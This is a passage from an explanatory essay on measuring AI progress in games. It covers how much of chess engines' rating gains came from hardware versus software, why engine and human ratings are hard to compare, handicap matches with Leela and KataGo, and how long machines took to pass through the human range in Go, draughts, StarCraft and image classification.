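In the repeat, hippke also halved the number of positions repeatedly and measured how much the rating fell each time. From 17.5 million positions a move, where Stockfish 8 was rated 3302, the first four halvings lowered its rating by 14, 20, 28 and 35 points. From 68,000 positions a move, where it was rated 2802, four halvings lowered its rating by 899 points in all. The same sixteenfold cut in computing power thus lowered the rating about nine times as much from the lower starting point.

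The steps are uneven. The engine lost 108 points from one halving in the middle, then 67 and 53 from the next two. The exact shape of the curve also depends on the engine. In a similar experiment, Houdini 3 still gained more than 70 points from a doubling at speeds where Stockfish 8 gained less. But a curve that is steep for weak play and flat for strong play fits Ken Thompson's finding with Belle.

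### Old engines on new machines

Running a new engine slowly shows how good the software would have been on old hardware. A separate test is needed to find how much an old engine would gain from a modern computer, and *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports one with Rebel 6. Rebel 6 was rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium PC, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on a 2020 PC, a total gap of 1,215 points.

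Rebel 6 played Stockfish 13 under equal conditions on a rented modern server. It drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63. The modern computer had therefore raised Rebel's rating from 2415 to 2689. By this count, hardware accounts for 274 points of the original gap, or 23%, and software for the other 77%.

In a comparison over a shorter period, hardware accounted for a larger share of the improvement. Between 2013 and 2021, the fastest processor for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Eight times the computing power raised the rating of Stockfish 3, from 2013, by 189 points. On an independent rating list, versions 3 and 13 were 379 points apart, so hardware accounted for half the gap. In the Stockfish developers' own tests, which match one version against another, the gap was 631 points, and hardware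 accounted for only 30%. The independent list is the better guide because, as hippke points out, matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate the gains.

Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so improvements in the software halved the computing power required about every 19 months. The software improved faster between versions 14 and 17. Even in the shortest games, version 17 needed a sixth of the computing power to match version 14, which amounts to a halving every 15 months.

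The results are easier to compare after conversion to one unit, the number of rating points gained from ten times the computing power:

| Engine | Range or period | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belle | ratings of 1400 to 2000 | 257 |
| Stockfish 8 | ratings of 1903 to 2802 | 747 |
| Stockfish 8 | ratings of 2802 to 3205 | 335 |
| Stockfish 8 | ratings of 3205 to 3302 | 81 |
| Rebel 6 | ratings of 2415 to 2689 | 119 |
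| Stockfish 3 | hardware of 2013 to 2021 | 209 |

Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 points is well inside this range, but so are values less than half as large. No single number describes how much a chess engine gains from better hardware. Rebel gained less from a modern computer than Stockfish 8 did at similar ratings, presumably because Rebel's programmers had designed it for computers that could examine far fewer positions.

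### Why the split depends on the level of play

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the experiments that hippke later ran, and offered prizes for them. Christiano divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The last doesn't fit a simple split between hardware and software, because it adds little without both.

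Christiano's design has two matches. The first tests how little computing power the new engine needs to match the old engine on its old computer. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. The second tests how much computing power the old engine would need to match the new engine on its new computer. In this match the old engine is also at a disadvantage because it is badly adapted to a large computer, so the software seems to have improved more.

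Stockfish 13 matched Rebel 6 while examining 20,000 positions a move to Rebel's 16 million, an 800-fold reduction. Rebel was running on a modern computer, so even this figure may partly reflect software's adaptation to newer hardware. Nobody has found how much computing power Rebel would need to match Stockfish 13. If it kept gaining 119 points for every tenfold increase, closing the 941-point gap would take nearly 100 million times as much, and probably more because its gains would shrink. The software of 2021 was therefore 800 times as efficient as that of the 1990s at Rebel's level of play and, by this estimate, tens of millions of times as efficient at Stockfish's.

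Over shorter periods, the two comparisons may give similar results. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computing power to reach version 13's level, and version 13 could match version 3 with about a thirtieth of the computing power. But hippke based the second figure on only ten games.

The order in which we make the changes matters too. These are approximate ratings for Rebel 6 and Stockfish 8 at two speeds, with one value estimated from the measurements on either side of it:

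| Engine | 90,000 positions a move | 17.5 million positions a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2870 | 3302 |

The strongest combination of software and hardware is 887 points above the weakest. Hardware contributes 274 of those points, or 31%, if Rebel gets the faster computer before the new software comes in, and about 430, or 49%, if the new software comes first. Software contributes the rest. The two hardware figures differ by about 160 points because the new engine was built for large searches, so it gains more than Rebel from a computer able to run them.

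These ratings come from different lists, and engines do different amounts of work on each position, so the percentages are only illustrative. Even with perfect data, the contributions of hardware and software would not simply sum to the total improvement whenever the value of a faster computer depends on the software it runs.

This also explains why hardware's share of the progress depends on the length of the period. hippke attributes half the progress to hardware over about ten years, but less than a quarter over 25 years. An old engine gains less and less from each doubling of speed, so over a longer period, running it on a newer computer can close only a smaller share of the gap. Grace's estimate of roughly half each is reasonable for engines a decade apart, but it doesn't hold for every period.

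### Computing power spent before the game

All these experiments count only the computing power an engine uses while it plays, but modern engines also use a great deal to train their networks. Stockfish's developers trained the networks for version 18 on more than 100 billion positions that another engine, Lc0, had evaluated, and those for version 19 on hundreds of billions. When a trained network runs on an old computer, its advantage counts as a software improvement, although nobody could have trained it on the computers of the 1990s.

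Testing needs computing power too. The project tries each proposed change in thousands of games and keeps it only if the engine scores better. A few hundred games would be too few to detect an improvement of two or three points. In 2019 a volunteer connected a whole data centre, and at times 17,466 processor cores were playing 25,600 games a minute.

Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old engine's developers had available, or at least to measure its effect. That is feasible for stored endgame solutions, which added about 16 points to Stockfish 11 and only 3 to version 15. It is much harder for neural networks, because an engine built around a network can't play properly without it. Stockfish 8 predates the project's networks, but its programmers chose many of its settings by playing vast numbers of test games. So even the experiment that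 best isolates software includes some of the benefit of faster hardware.

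## Why machine ratings and human ratings are hard to compare

Chess engines gained a little over 40 rating points a year while overtaking the best humans, whereas the human record has risen by about 2 points a year. But engines earned most of their points against other engines, and humans earned theirs against other humans. Engines now win almost every game against people when neither side has a handicap, so hardly anyone arranges the games that would link the two pools. As a result, the same rating can reflect different levels of skill in a machine and a person, and a one-point gain can reflect different amounts of improvement.

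### How the Swedish list got its level

When the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began its rating list in 1984, many club players could still beat the computers on it. The association entered computers in serious human tournaments and used the results of several hundred games to set the level of the whole list. In about 1995, it explained that a computer that played enough games against Swedes would end up close to its listed rating. The list followed the Swedish national scale, on which ratings were about 150 points lower than on the American scale.

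The computers' ratings repeatedly turned out to be too high. According to a table in the Chessprogramming wiki, the association lowered the ratings on its list by 49 and then 23 points in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989. It lowered them by another 100 in 2000. The corrections were all downward and total about 280 points.

Repeated corrections in the same direction suggest that computers were gaining points on the list faster than they were gaining on people. One correction would have been enough if only the overall level of the ratings had been wrong. ChessBase's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* makes this argument about the correction of 2000. Faster hardware was adding about 40 points a year to computers' ratings and better software about 30, yet computers were clearly not gaining 70 points a year on human players.

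Lowering the whole list changes the date when machines appear to overtake people, but not a rate of progress calculated from a single edition. The list rose 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, and at that pace 100 points is about two years of progress.

By the mid-1990s, SSDF already had trouble arranging meaningful games against people. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* uses 162,991 games played by 435 computers, but the last recorded correction to the human level had been made 23 years earlier.

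### Why the unit differs as well

A few months before the correction of 2000, Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that lowering the whole list would not be enough. The ratings were too spread out compared with the programs' results against people, with the best programs rated too high and the weakest too low.

Tomic explained this by saying the programs were too much alike. They were all good at short-range tactics and poor at strategy, so the one that calculated a little further kept winning. People differ in more ways, and a weakness in one part of the game can offset a player's advantage in another. Tomic compared this to taking steps in space. Two steps in one direction take a player 2 units away from an opponent, but if the steps can go in either of two directions at right angles, the average distance is only 1.80, and with three directions it is 1.71.

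This is only an analogy, but it led to a proposal to replace the 400 in Elo's formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between engines. For any given score, the rating gap is proportional to that constant, so using 300 would shrink every gap by a quarter and using 200 would halve it.

John Kominek, who runs large engine tournaments as a hobby, suggests another reason in the forum thread *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026). People sometimes agree to a quick draw, for example to secure third prize in the last round, while engines keep playing. Stronger humans therefore win less often than they could, which narrows the gaps between human ratings.

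Estimates of how many human rating points an engine rating point is worth vary. In *CCRL scaling versus human player* (Picado and Kaufman, 2019), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and one of the programmers of the engine Komodo, suggested scaling down the rating gaps on two volunteer-run engine lists, to 70% on CEGT and perhaps 85% on CCRL's slower list. CCRL's gaps are already narrower because it calculates ratings with Bayeselo. Laskos (2020), in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, counted 300 engine points as 200 human ones, but only above about 2600.

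Below that level, Laskos thought the difference went the other way. The tiny engine Micro-Max had a CCRL rating of 1900 but played at no more than 1500 against people. This was partly because it repeated its moves, so a person who had beaten it once could win the same way again. By 2020, the rating gaps between weaker players on FIDE's list were also much too wide, which would have made the gaps between engines look small by comparison.

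In the same discussion, Kaufman came to doubt that engine ratings still needed shrinking. The old conversion came from a time when FIDE's high rating floor had compressed the human list. No one rated much above 2800 had played recorded games against engines, so a conversion for engines rated 3500 was an extrapolation. Laskos maintained that the top engines' lead over humans was exaggerated, but conceded that the relationship was not linear. Neither could settle the question without more games between people and engines.

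### Fitting engine ratings to Lichess

A more recent conversion comes from the Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines in controlled matches and also runs 13 bots on Lichess. From the bots' two sets of ratings, it derives a provisional formula:

Lichess rating ≈ index / 1.8225 + 987

The 987 adjusts the level and the 1.8225 adjusts the unit. An engine that gained 50 index points a year would gain 50/1.8225, or about 27, on the Lichess scale. These are the ratings of five of the bots in blitz, which gives each player a few minutes:

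| Bot | Index | Lichess blitz | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0 | 446 | 987 |
| Stockfish 18, weakest bot | 1427 | 1685 | 1770 |
| Sykora | 2484 | 2521 | 2350 |
| Anodos | 2547 | 2311 | 2385 |
| Stockfish 18, strongest bot | 3582 | 2981 | 2952 |

The formula fits the overall trend but not every bot. Anodos is 63 points above Sykora on the index but 210 points below it on Lichess. The conversion also depends on which bots we use. If we use the weakest and strongest Stockfish bots, 50 index points equal 30 Lichess points in blitz and 28 in bullet, an even faster format. If we use the corresponding bots of another engine, Reckless, they equal 30 and 22. The index's ratings do not yet use the formula.

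The index also does not report whether the bots' opponents were people or other bots, so the conversion may not be to a human scale at all. In the thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (Kaufman, 2021), one user complained that the many Stockfish bots on Lichess pushed down the ratings of other bots. Kaufman found a bot rated 1705 that consistently gained points against people and lost them to engines. If the index's bots mostly played other bots, the formula mainly compares two pools of engines.

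The figure of 27 is therefore better as evidence that the size of a point varies than as a way to convert engine points into human points. Even a corrected rate of 22 points a year would still be almost ten times the 2.3 points a year by which the human record rose up to 2014, so the difference in units would have to be far larger than any of these estimates to account for the gap between the machine and human rates.

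### How the test changes the rate

An engine's rate of improvement also depends on how the testers run the games. The Computer Chess Index has played versions of Stockfish on the same computer and with the same opening book at three time limits:

| Time for each player | Stockfish 12 | Stockfish 18 | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds + 0.08 a move | 3326 | 3553 | 227 | 42 |
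| 60 seconds + 0.6 a move | 3488 | 3627 | 139 | 26 |
| 144 seconds + 1.12 a move | 3530 | 3665 | 135 | 25 |

The two versions came out 5.4 years apart, and the improvement from one to the other was 42 points a year in the fastest games and 25 in the slowest. Comparing ratings across time limits is a mistake, however. In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz asked how Stockfish 17.1 could be rated almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list and 3600 on its slower list. Kominek replied that neither number was wrong, because no games connected the two lists.

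Kominek's own tests help explain the difference in rates. With more time, both versions make fewer mistakes, so the better one has fewer chances to win. With very little time, the engines are too weak to exploit many of each other's mistakes. For Stockfish 12 and later, the gap between versions is largest when each examines between about 16,000 and 262,000 positions a move. Kominek estimates that engines on the computers used for top tournaments examine roughly 2 billion positions a move in blitz and 137 billion at classical time limits. A faster computer has much the same effect as a longer time limit, so testers who upgrade their hardware can shrink the gaps between strong engines.

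The opening can matter even more. Kominek used 324 starting positions in which the kings and rooks stand on their normal squares but the other pieces are shuffled. Ten top engines played twelve engines rated about 160 points lower, and the rating gap Kominek calculated for each position ranged from 84 to 245 points. The normal chess starting position gave the third-smallest gap. So a tester could make the same engines' progress look nearly three times as fast by changing the starting position.

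### The draw ceiling

All these effects are related to draws. Suppose the weaker of two engines can secure a draw in a share q of its games, however strong its opponent, and loses the rest. The stronger engine then scores 1 − q/2, and by Elo's formula the gap between them cannot be more than

400 × log₁₀((2 − q)/q)

If the weaker engine in a match can draw half its games, even a perfect opponent can rate at most 191 points above it. That limit falls to 70 points if the weaker engine draws 80% of its games, and to 35 points if it draws 90%.

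Top engines are probably close to this ceiling when they start from the normal position. The vast majority of their games end in draws, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*. The same is true of correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and have about five days for each move. According to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the 33rd correspondence world championship had produced 126 draws and no decisive games. Even much weaker engines can draw some games against top engines. One contributor to *Real engine ELO* regularly plays the old engine Crafty against the latest versions of Stockfish and Lc0, and Crafty almost always gets at least one draw in ten games. One draw and nine losses would put Crafty only about 510 rating points behind.

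To get more decisive games, testers start from unbalanced openings, which each engine plays with both colours. They often choose positions in which one side is ahead by about a pawn, so that a win and a draw are about equally likely. If the position is too unbalanced, both engines win with the better side and the test still fails to separate them. An advantage of 0.8 pawns may be too small and lead almost always to draws. But more balanced openings can also work. The position that best separated the engines in Kominek's tests gave White an advantage of only 0.34 pawns.

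Testers can also score each pair of games as one result. Suppose the better engine wins 40 of 100 pairs by 1½ to ½, and the other 60 end level. It scores 60% by game, which corresponds to a rating gap of 70 points. If each pair is scored as one result, with a level pair counting as a draw, it scores 70%, which corresponds to a gap of 147 points. If it won every pair by 1½ to ½, it would score 75% by game, for a gap of 191 points, but 100% by pair, and the gap would have no upper limit.

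Even with carefully chosen openings, the top engines can be close when testers count individual games. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the April 2026 final of a leading engine championship, a gap of 63 rating points (Blass 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). Lc0 had lost the six previous finals by the equivalent of 14 to 60 points.

Unbalanced openings and paired scoring are good for finding out which engine is better. But people start from the normal position and FIDE rates each game separately, so a gap measured with either method is even harder to convert into human rating points.

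### Kominek's self-play experiment

An experiment Kominek ran in January 2023 shows how misleading an engine's rating can become when too few pairings connect the players in the pool. Kominek first held a large tournament in which engines examined up to 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) positions a move, and set the level of the ratings using one engine's CCRL rating. He then kept doubling the number of positions, up to 2²⁹ (about 537 million), but at this stage each version of Stockfish played only against copies of itself that searched more or fewer positions.

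The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose above 4000 with no sign of levelling off. Those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use neural networks, levelled off near 3600. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that version 10 should score over 90% against version 15.1 when both have the largest search, but Kominek considered it obvious that version 15.1 would win easily.

Kominek later tested the ratings of two of the older versions directly. Version 10 had reached a slightly higher rating than version 11 through self-play, but when both used the largest search, version 11 won the match by 39 rating points, with 123 wins, 475 draws and 50 losses.

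The draw ceiling explains the strange ratings. When version 11 played itself, doubling the search from 268 million positions to 537 million still gained about 45 points, because the copy with the smaller search kept making mistakes that the other could exploit. The newer versions defended better and could always draw from some of the starting positions, even against a copy that searched much further, so they gained less from each doubling. Over many doublings, this gave the older versions a large but meaningless lead in rating.

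Although every match in the experiment was genuine, adding up the gaps within each version and comparing the totals produced an error, because the versions played no games against each other at the largest searches. Kominek concludes that testers should link engines as strongly as possible to others both above and below them. Otherwise the errors can be far larger than the published margins, which allow for chance but not for this kind of bias. Comparisons between human and engine ratings are at least as exposed to this bias, since so few games connect the two.

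### Handicap matches as a bridge

Around the turn of the century, games between people and top engines could still help compare their ratings. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Kaufman recalls that the engine Junior 5 performed at about 2700 in nine games against top players in 1998, although its CCRL rating would have been no higher than 2600. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas later used verified games against FIDE-rated players to rate another engine, Brutus, at 2730 to 2740. In 2006 Deep Fritz 10, which has a CCRL rating of 2830, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, who was allowed to see the engine's opening book during the games. Kaufman concluded that CCRL's ratings at this level were too low by FIDE's standards, whereas the Swedish list's ratings had been too high in 2000.

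Today a person needs a handicap for the result to be uncertain. Lc0, also called Leela, has versions that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes the first two matches below. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives the results against Joel Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives those against Hikaru Nakamura. The last row comes from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025).

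| Date | Opponent | Missing piece | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | fast | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | fast | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8½–½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
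| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average about 2166 | rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Leela's score rose from 30% to 68% between their matches, a gain of about 280 rating points in nine months, though from only 24 games. Between the matches, Leela's developers had trained a network for games with a missing piece. This network avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated, which gives a human opponent more chances to make mistakes. Much of the gain was therefore in playing with a handicap, and it may not have made Leela better at ordinary chess.

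The results also depend heavily on how long the human can think. Playing blitz without a rook, Leela performed at 2909 against players from the world's top 50. In the slow games in Jerusalem, where it also played without a rook and still moved at blitz speed, it performed at 2321, almost 600 points lower. Many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably underrated, so the true difference may be smaller. But it is large enough that any statement about how far engines are ahead of people should specify the time limit.

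A machine's rating against humans also depends on which human rating scale is used. In early 2026 Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight and played more than 400 blitz games against strong players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) converts the results of these games into four performance ratings: 2614 using the opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 using their Lichess ratings and 3036 using their Chess.com ratings.

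After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated that Leela without a knight would be an even match for a player rated about 2600 in classical chess. He values a knight at about three pawns at the start of the game, and by Labelle's curve a pawn is worth about 230 points between players rated 2200. Three pawns would then be worth 690 points, which would put Leela at nearly 3300 on FIDE's scale in ordinary games. For comparison, Laskos's conversion turns an engine rating of 3600 into about 3270.

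This agreement may be a coincidence. A pawn is probably worth more than 230 points at grandmaster level, which would raise the estimate. But Leela's special training for handicap games would lower it, because its results when it starts without a knight exaggerate its strength in normal games. Kaufman's figure of 2600 is also based on few slow games at knight odds. Still, 3300 is a reasonable guess, and it suggests that the top engines' ratings are a few hundred points too high if we read them on the human scale.

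Handicap matches in Go are just as hard to interpret. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A two-stone handicap is worth about a stone and a half, or 450 rating points if each stone is worth an estimated 300 points among professionals. But the ratings that Bilalić and colleagues cite put AlphaZero more than 1,000 points ahead of the best human.

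Three games are too few to establish that the real gap is only 450 points, and Shin was not confident of repeating the result. Shin had spent months studying KataGo and noticed that it did not take desperate risks when it was behind. Leela improved greatly at handicap chess once its developers trained it for it, so a version of KataGo trained to give handicaps might well have won the match.

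## How long machines took to pass through the human range in Go and other games

Handicap matches help to measure how far machines are ahead of people. The crossing time measures how long they took to rise from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. For a machine that improves at a steady rate,

crossing time = width of the human range / yearly improvement

The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on where that range is taken to start and end. Chess engines took about 49 years to go from a rating of 800 to above every human, gaining about 43 points a year. The crossing is nine years shorter if a beginner is rated 1200 instead of 800, and 23 years shorter if the range starts with a club player rated 1800. In Go, the top professionals are at roughly 9 dan on the amateur scale, 38 stones above a beginner at 30 kyu. A program gaining one stone a year would take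 38 years to cross that range, or 28 years if it started from 20 kyu.

### A stone a year in Go

Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program, in 1968, and it could just beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Jon Diamond's program, written in London in 1973, played at about 20 to 25 kyu. In 1978 Interim.2's programmers reported that it had beaten a 22 kyu player, so Go programs showed little progress in their first decade.

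The Ing Foundation of Taiwan began a yearly tournament for Go programs in 1987. The winning program then played trainee professionals, who were about as strong as 6 dan amateurs, with a handicap of extra stones on the board. Wins with smaller handicaps earned larger prizes, and the prize for a win without a handicap was more than a million US dollars. By the time the sponsorship ended in 2001, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

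From these matches, Grace estimates that programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year. The smallest winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change over another three years. The program Zen19 gained almost one dan a year between 2009 and 2013 playing people on the Go server KGS. Grace estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013, though the earliest figures are informed guesses by people in the field.

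Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs gained 84 rating points a year from the 1970s to about 2021. They converted ranks to ratings with the European Go Federation's scale. If they used the federation's older rules, in which one rank is 100 points, this is a little over 0.8 stones a year, close to Grace's figure.

Go programs barely improved from about 2000 to 2006, even as processors got faster, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program evaluates moves by playing out thousands of partly random games from the current position, spending most of them on the moves that are doing best. A faster computer can play out more games, so better hardware began to help again.

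The handicaps that programs needed against professionals then fell quickly. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8 dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. In 2012 Zen beat the 9 dan professional Takemiya Masaki with four stones. After that, progress slowed again. Crazy Stone won with four stones in 2014, and in March 2015 it lost with three against another 9 dan, Cho Chikun. The website computer-go.info lists these matches.

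How much of this progress came from hardware is as uncertain as it is in chess. In tests that Grace cites, doubling the computing power added about 100 points, and less at higher levels, which is consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. Thompson and colleagues find that the computing power of Go programs has doubled about every year since 1990, and that a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more points. This works out to 74 points a year, nearly all of the 84 points gained. But computing power explains only 49% of the variation between Go programs, compared with 88% in chess. Hardware alone can also add very little, as it did in the years before 2006, so some of the 74 points a year should be attributed to better search.

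### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap. That same month Zen, the reigning computer Go champion, lost 3–1 to a 6 dan amateur. AlphaGo combined tree search with two kinds of neural network, a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that evaluated positions (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

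DeepMind soon made much stronger versions. The ratings and hardware below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), except for Crazy Stone's rating, which comes from *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Program | Known for | Rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
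| Crazy Stone | leading program before AlphaGo | about 1900 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | beating Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | learning without human games, October 2017 | 5185 | 4 TPUs |

A jump can be measured in years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts looks for jumps of ten years or more and finds none in chess. AlphaGo Fan was 1,244 points above Crazy Stone, which is 15 years of progress at 84 points a year, but this calculation probably mixes two scales. By Elo's formula, a stone equals about 250 points at the top amateur level, so 1,244 points is about five stones, or five years of progress at one stone a year.

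Hardware may explain most of that first jump. The day before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on computers of very different sizes. It was rated about 2200 on the smallest, which had a single GPU, and well over 3000 on the largest. The single-GPU rating was not far above Crazy Stone's. By these figures, roughly three quarters of AlphaGo Fan's lead came from running on more hardware than any earlier Go program. This may overstate the effect of hardware, because Crazy Stone might have gained less from the same computers. Nobody tested this, but in chess, old engines gained less from modern hardware than new ones did.

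DeepMind also put more effort into the problem. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas most earlier programs were written by one or two people or a university group. Brundage argues that a trend set by small teams with small computers was always a poor guide to what a large company could do. Even so, the trend gave a better forecast than some experts did. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended it and predicted that machines would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade.

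From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose by about 2,000 points while the number of chips used for play fell from 176 to 4. The chips were of different kinds, but total power consumption also fell sharply, so playing hardware can't explain the improvement. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design of the neural network each added about 600 points.

The training method changed too. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played against itself. In each position, a search guided by the network usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months. The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games, which shifted much of the computing from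 the match to the training.

Other programs soon caught up with the best humans. Late in 2016, Zen, running on one machine with four graphics cards, won one of three even games against Cho Chikun. This suggests that the new methods mattered more than DeepMind's hardware.

The break in the trend was real, but it made little difference to how long machines took to pass through the human range. In March 2015 Cho beat one leading program after giving it a three-stone handicap, and lost to another, DolBaram, after giving it four. That November Lian Xiao, a 7 dan professional, beat DolBaram when giving it four and then five stones, but lost when giving it six. The best programs other than AlphaGo were therefore three to five stones behind top professionals. Improving by one stone a year, they would have drawn level between 2018 and 2021, two to five years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

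AlphaGo's ratings may also exaggerate how far it went beyond the human range, because they come mostly from games between programs. AlphaGo Zero's lead of more than 1,400 points over AlphaGo Lee would equal nearly five stones at 300 points a stone. In December 2019 Lee Sedol beat the Korean program HanDol with a two-stone advantage, then lost to it without one, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020). HanDol was probably weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but Shin Jin-seo also had a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo in 2026.

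Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that machines took more than 30 years to cross the human range. That period ends in 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Three games don't prove that AlphaGo was the better player, but by October a new version could beat the May version 89 times out of 100. If the May version could beat Ke in at least 11% of games, the new one should have been at least his equal.

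The starting date is much less certain. Grace finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987, but they may have reached that level earlier, so the result is only a minimum. If Zobrist's and Diamond's programs did beat beginners, as reported, then machines entered the human range between 1968 and 1973 and took 44 to 49 years to pass through it, about as long as in chess.

### Draughts, StarCraft and pictures

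In English draughts (checkers), it is uncertain when machines reached beginner level and when they surpassed the best human player. IBM's Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that the program had reached beginner level mainly from a rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration to shareholders. The range ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Six draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but don't show that it was better.

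The end point for the computer game StarCraft is a lower level of skill. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa, who had finished about 13th on that year's main circuit. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) calls this a high professional level, which is fair, although its table of results labels it superhuman. As Korzekwa points out, the comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. The starting date of 1998 comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original game, while AlphaStar played the sequel.

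Machines passed through the human range much faster in image classification. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) draws its lower human baseline from five volunteers, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The upper baseline is one trained annotator's error rate of 5.1%. The best programs made 28.2% errors in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, so they passed the two baselines within three years of each other.

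| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | rated about 800, 1957 | rated above every human, 2006 | about 49 | AI Impacts |
| Go | better than beginners, by 1987 | better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 | Grace |
| English draughts | probably beginner level, 1956 | level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 | AI Impacts |
| StarCraft | beats new players, 1998 | beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 | Korzekwa |
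| Image classification | median of five volunteers, 2012 | one trained annotator, 2015 | 3 | AI Impacts |

The time in the last row is so short partly because the human range is narrow. The volunteers had been recognizing objects all their lives and only needed to learn the contest's categories, whereas a beginner at chess has only just learned the rules. The best annotator was also not the equivalent of a world champion, because nobody competes at labelling pictures. If the range started at the best volunteer, machines would have entered it after 2012 and crossed it in less than three years.

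Games can also have short crossing times. Brundage finds that programs learning to play Atari video games were near human level only around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, their average score across the games was about six times the human score, although the median was much lower. A few games with very high scores can raise the average, so the sixfold average doesn't mean the programs had become six times as skilled.

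### Poker, table tennis and racing

Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, so good players have to bluff and vary how they play. By early 2015 a team led by Michael Bowling had essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game with unrestricted bets. Matches need so many hands because luck decides most single hands. In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at tables of six. Poker's crossing time is hard to estimate because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers test programs for some tasks only against experts. Without games against weaker players, we don't know when machines reached beginner level.

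In physical games, a machine also has to see and move quickly. Robots have played table tennis since 1983, but Sony's Ace was the first to compete with experts under standard rules, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Ace is a robot arm with eight joints. It follows the ball with nine cameras and measures spin with three other systems.

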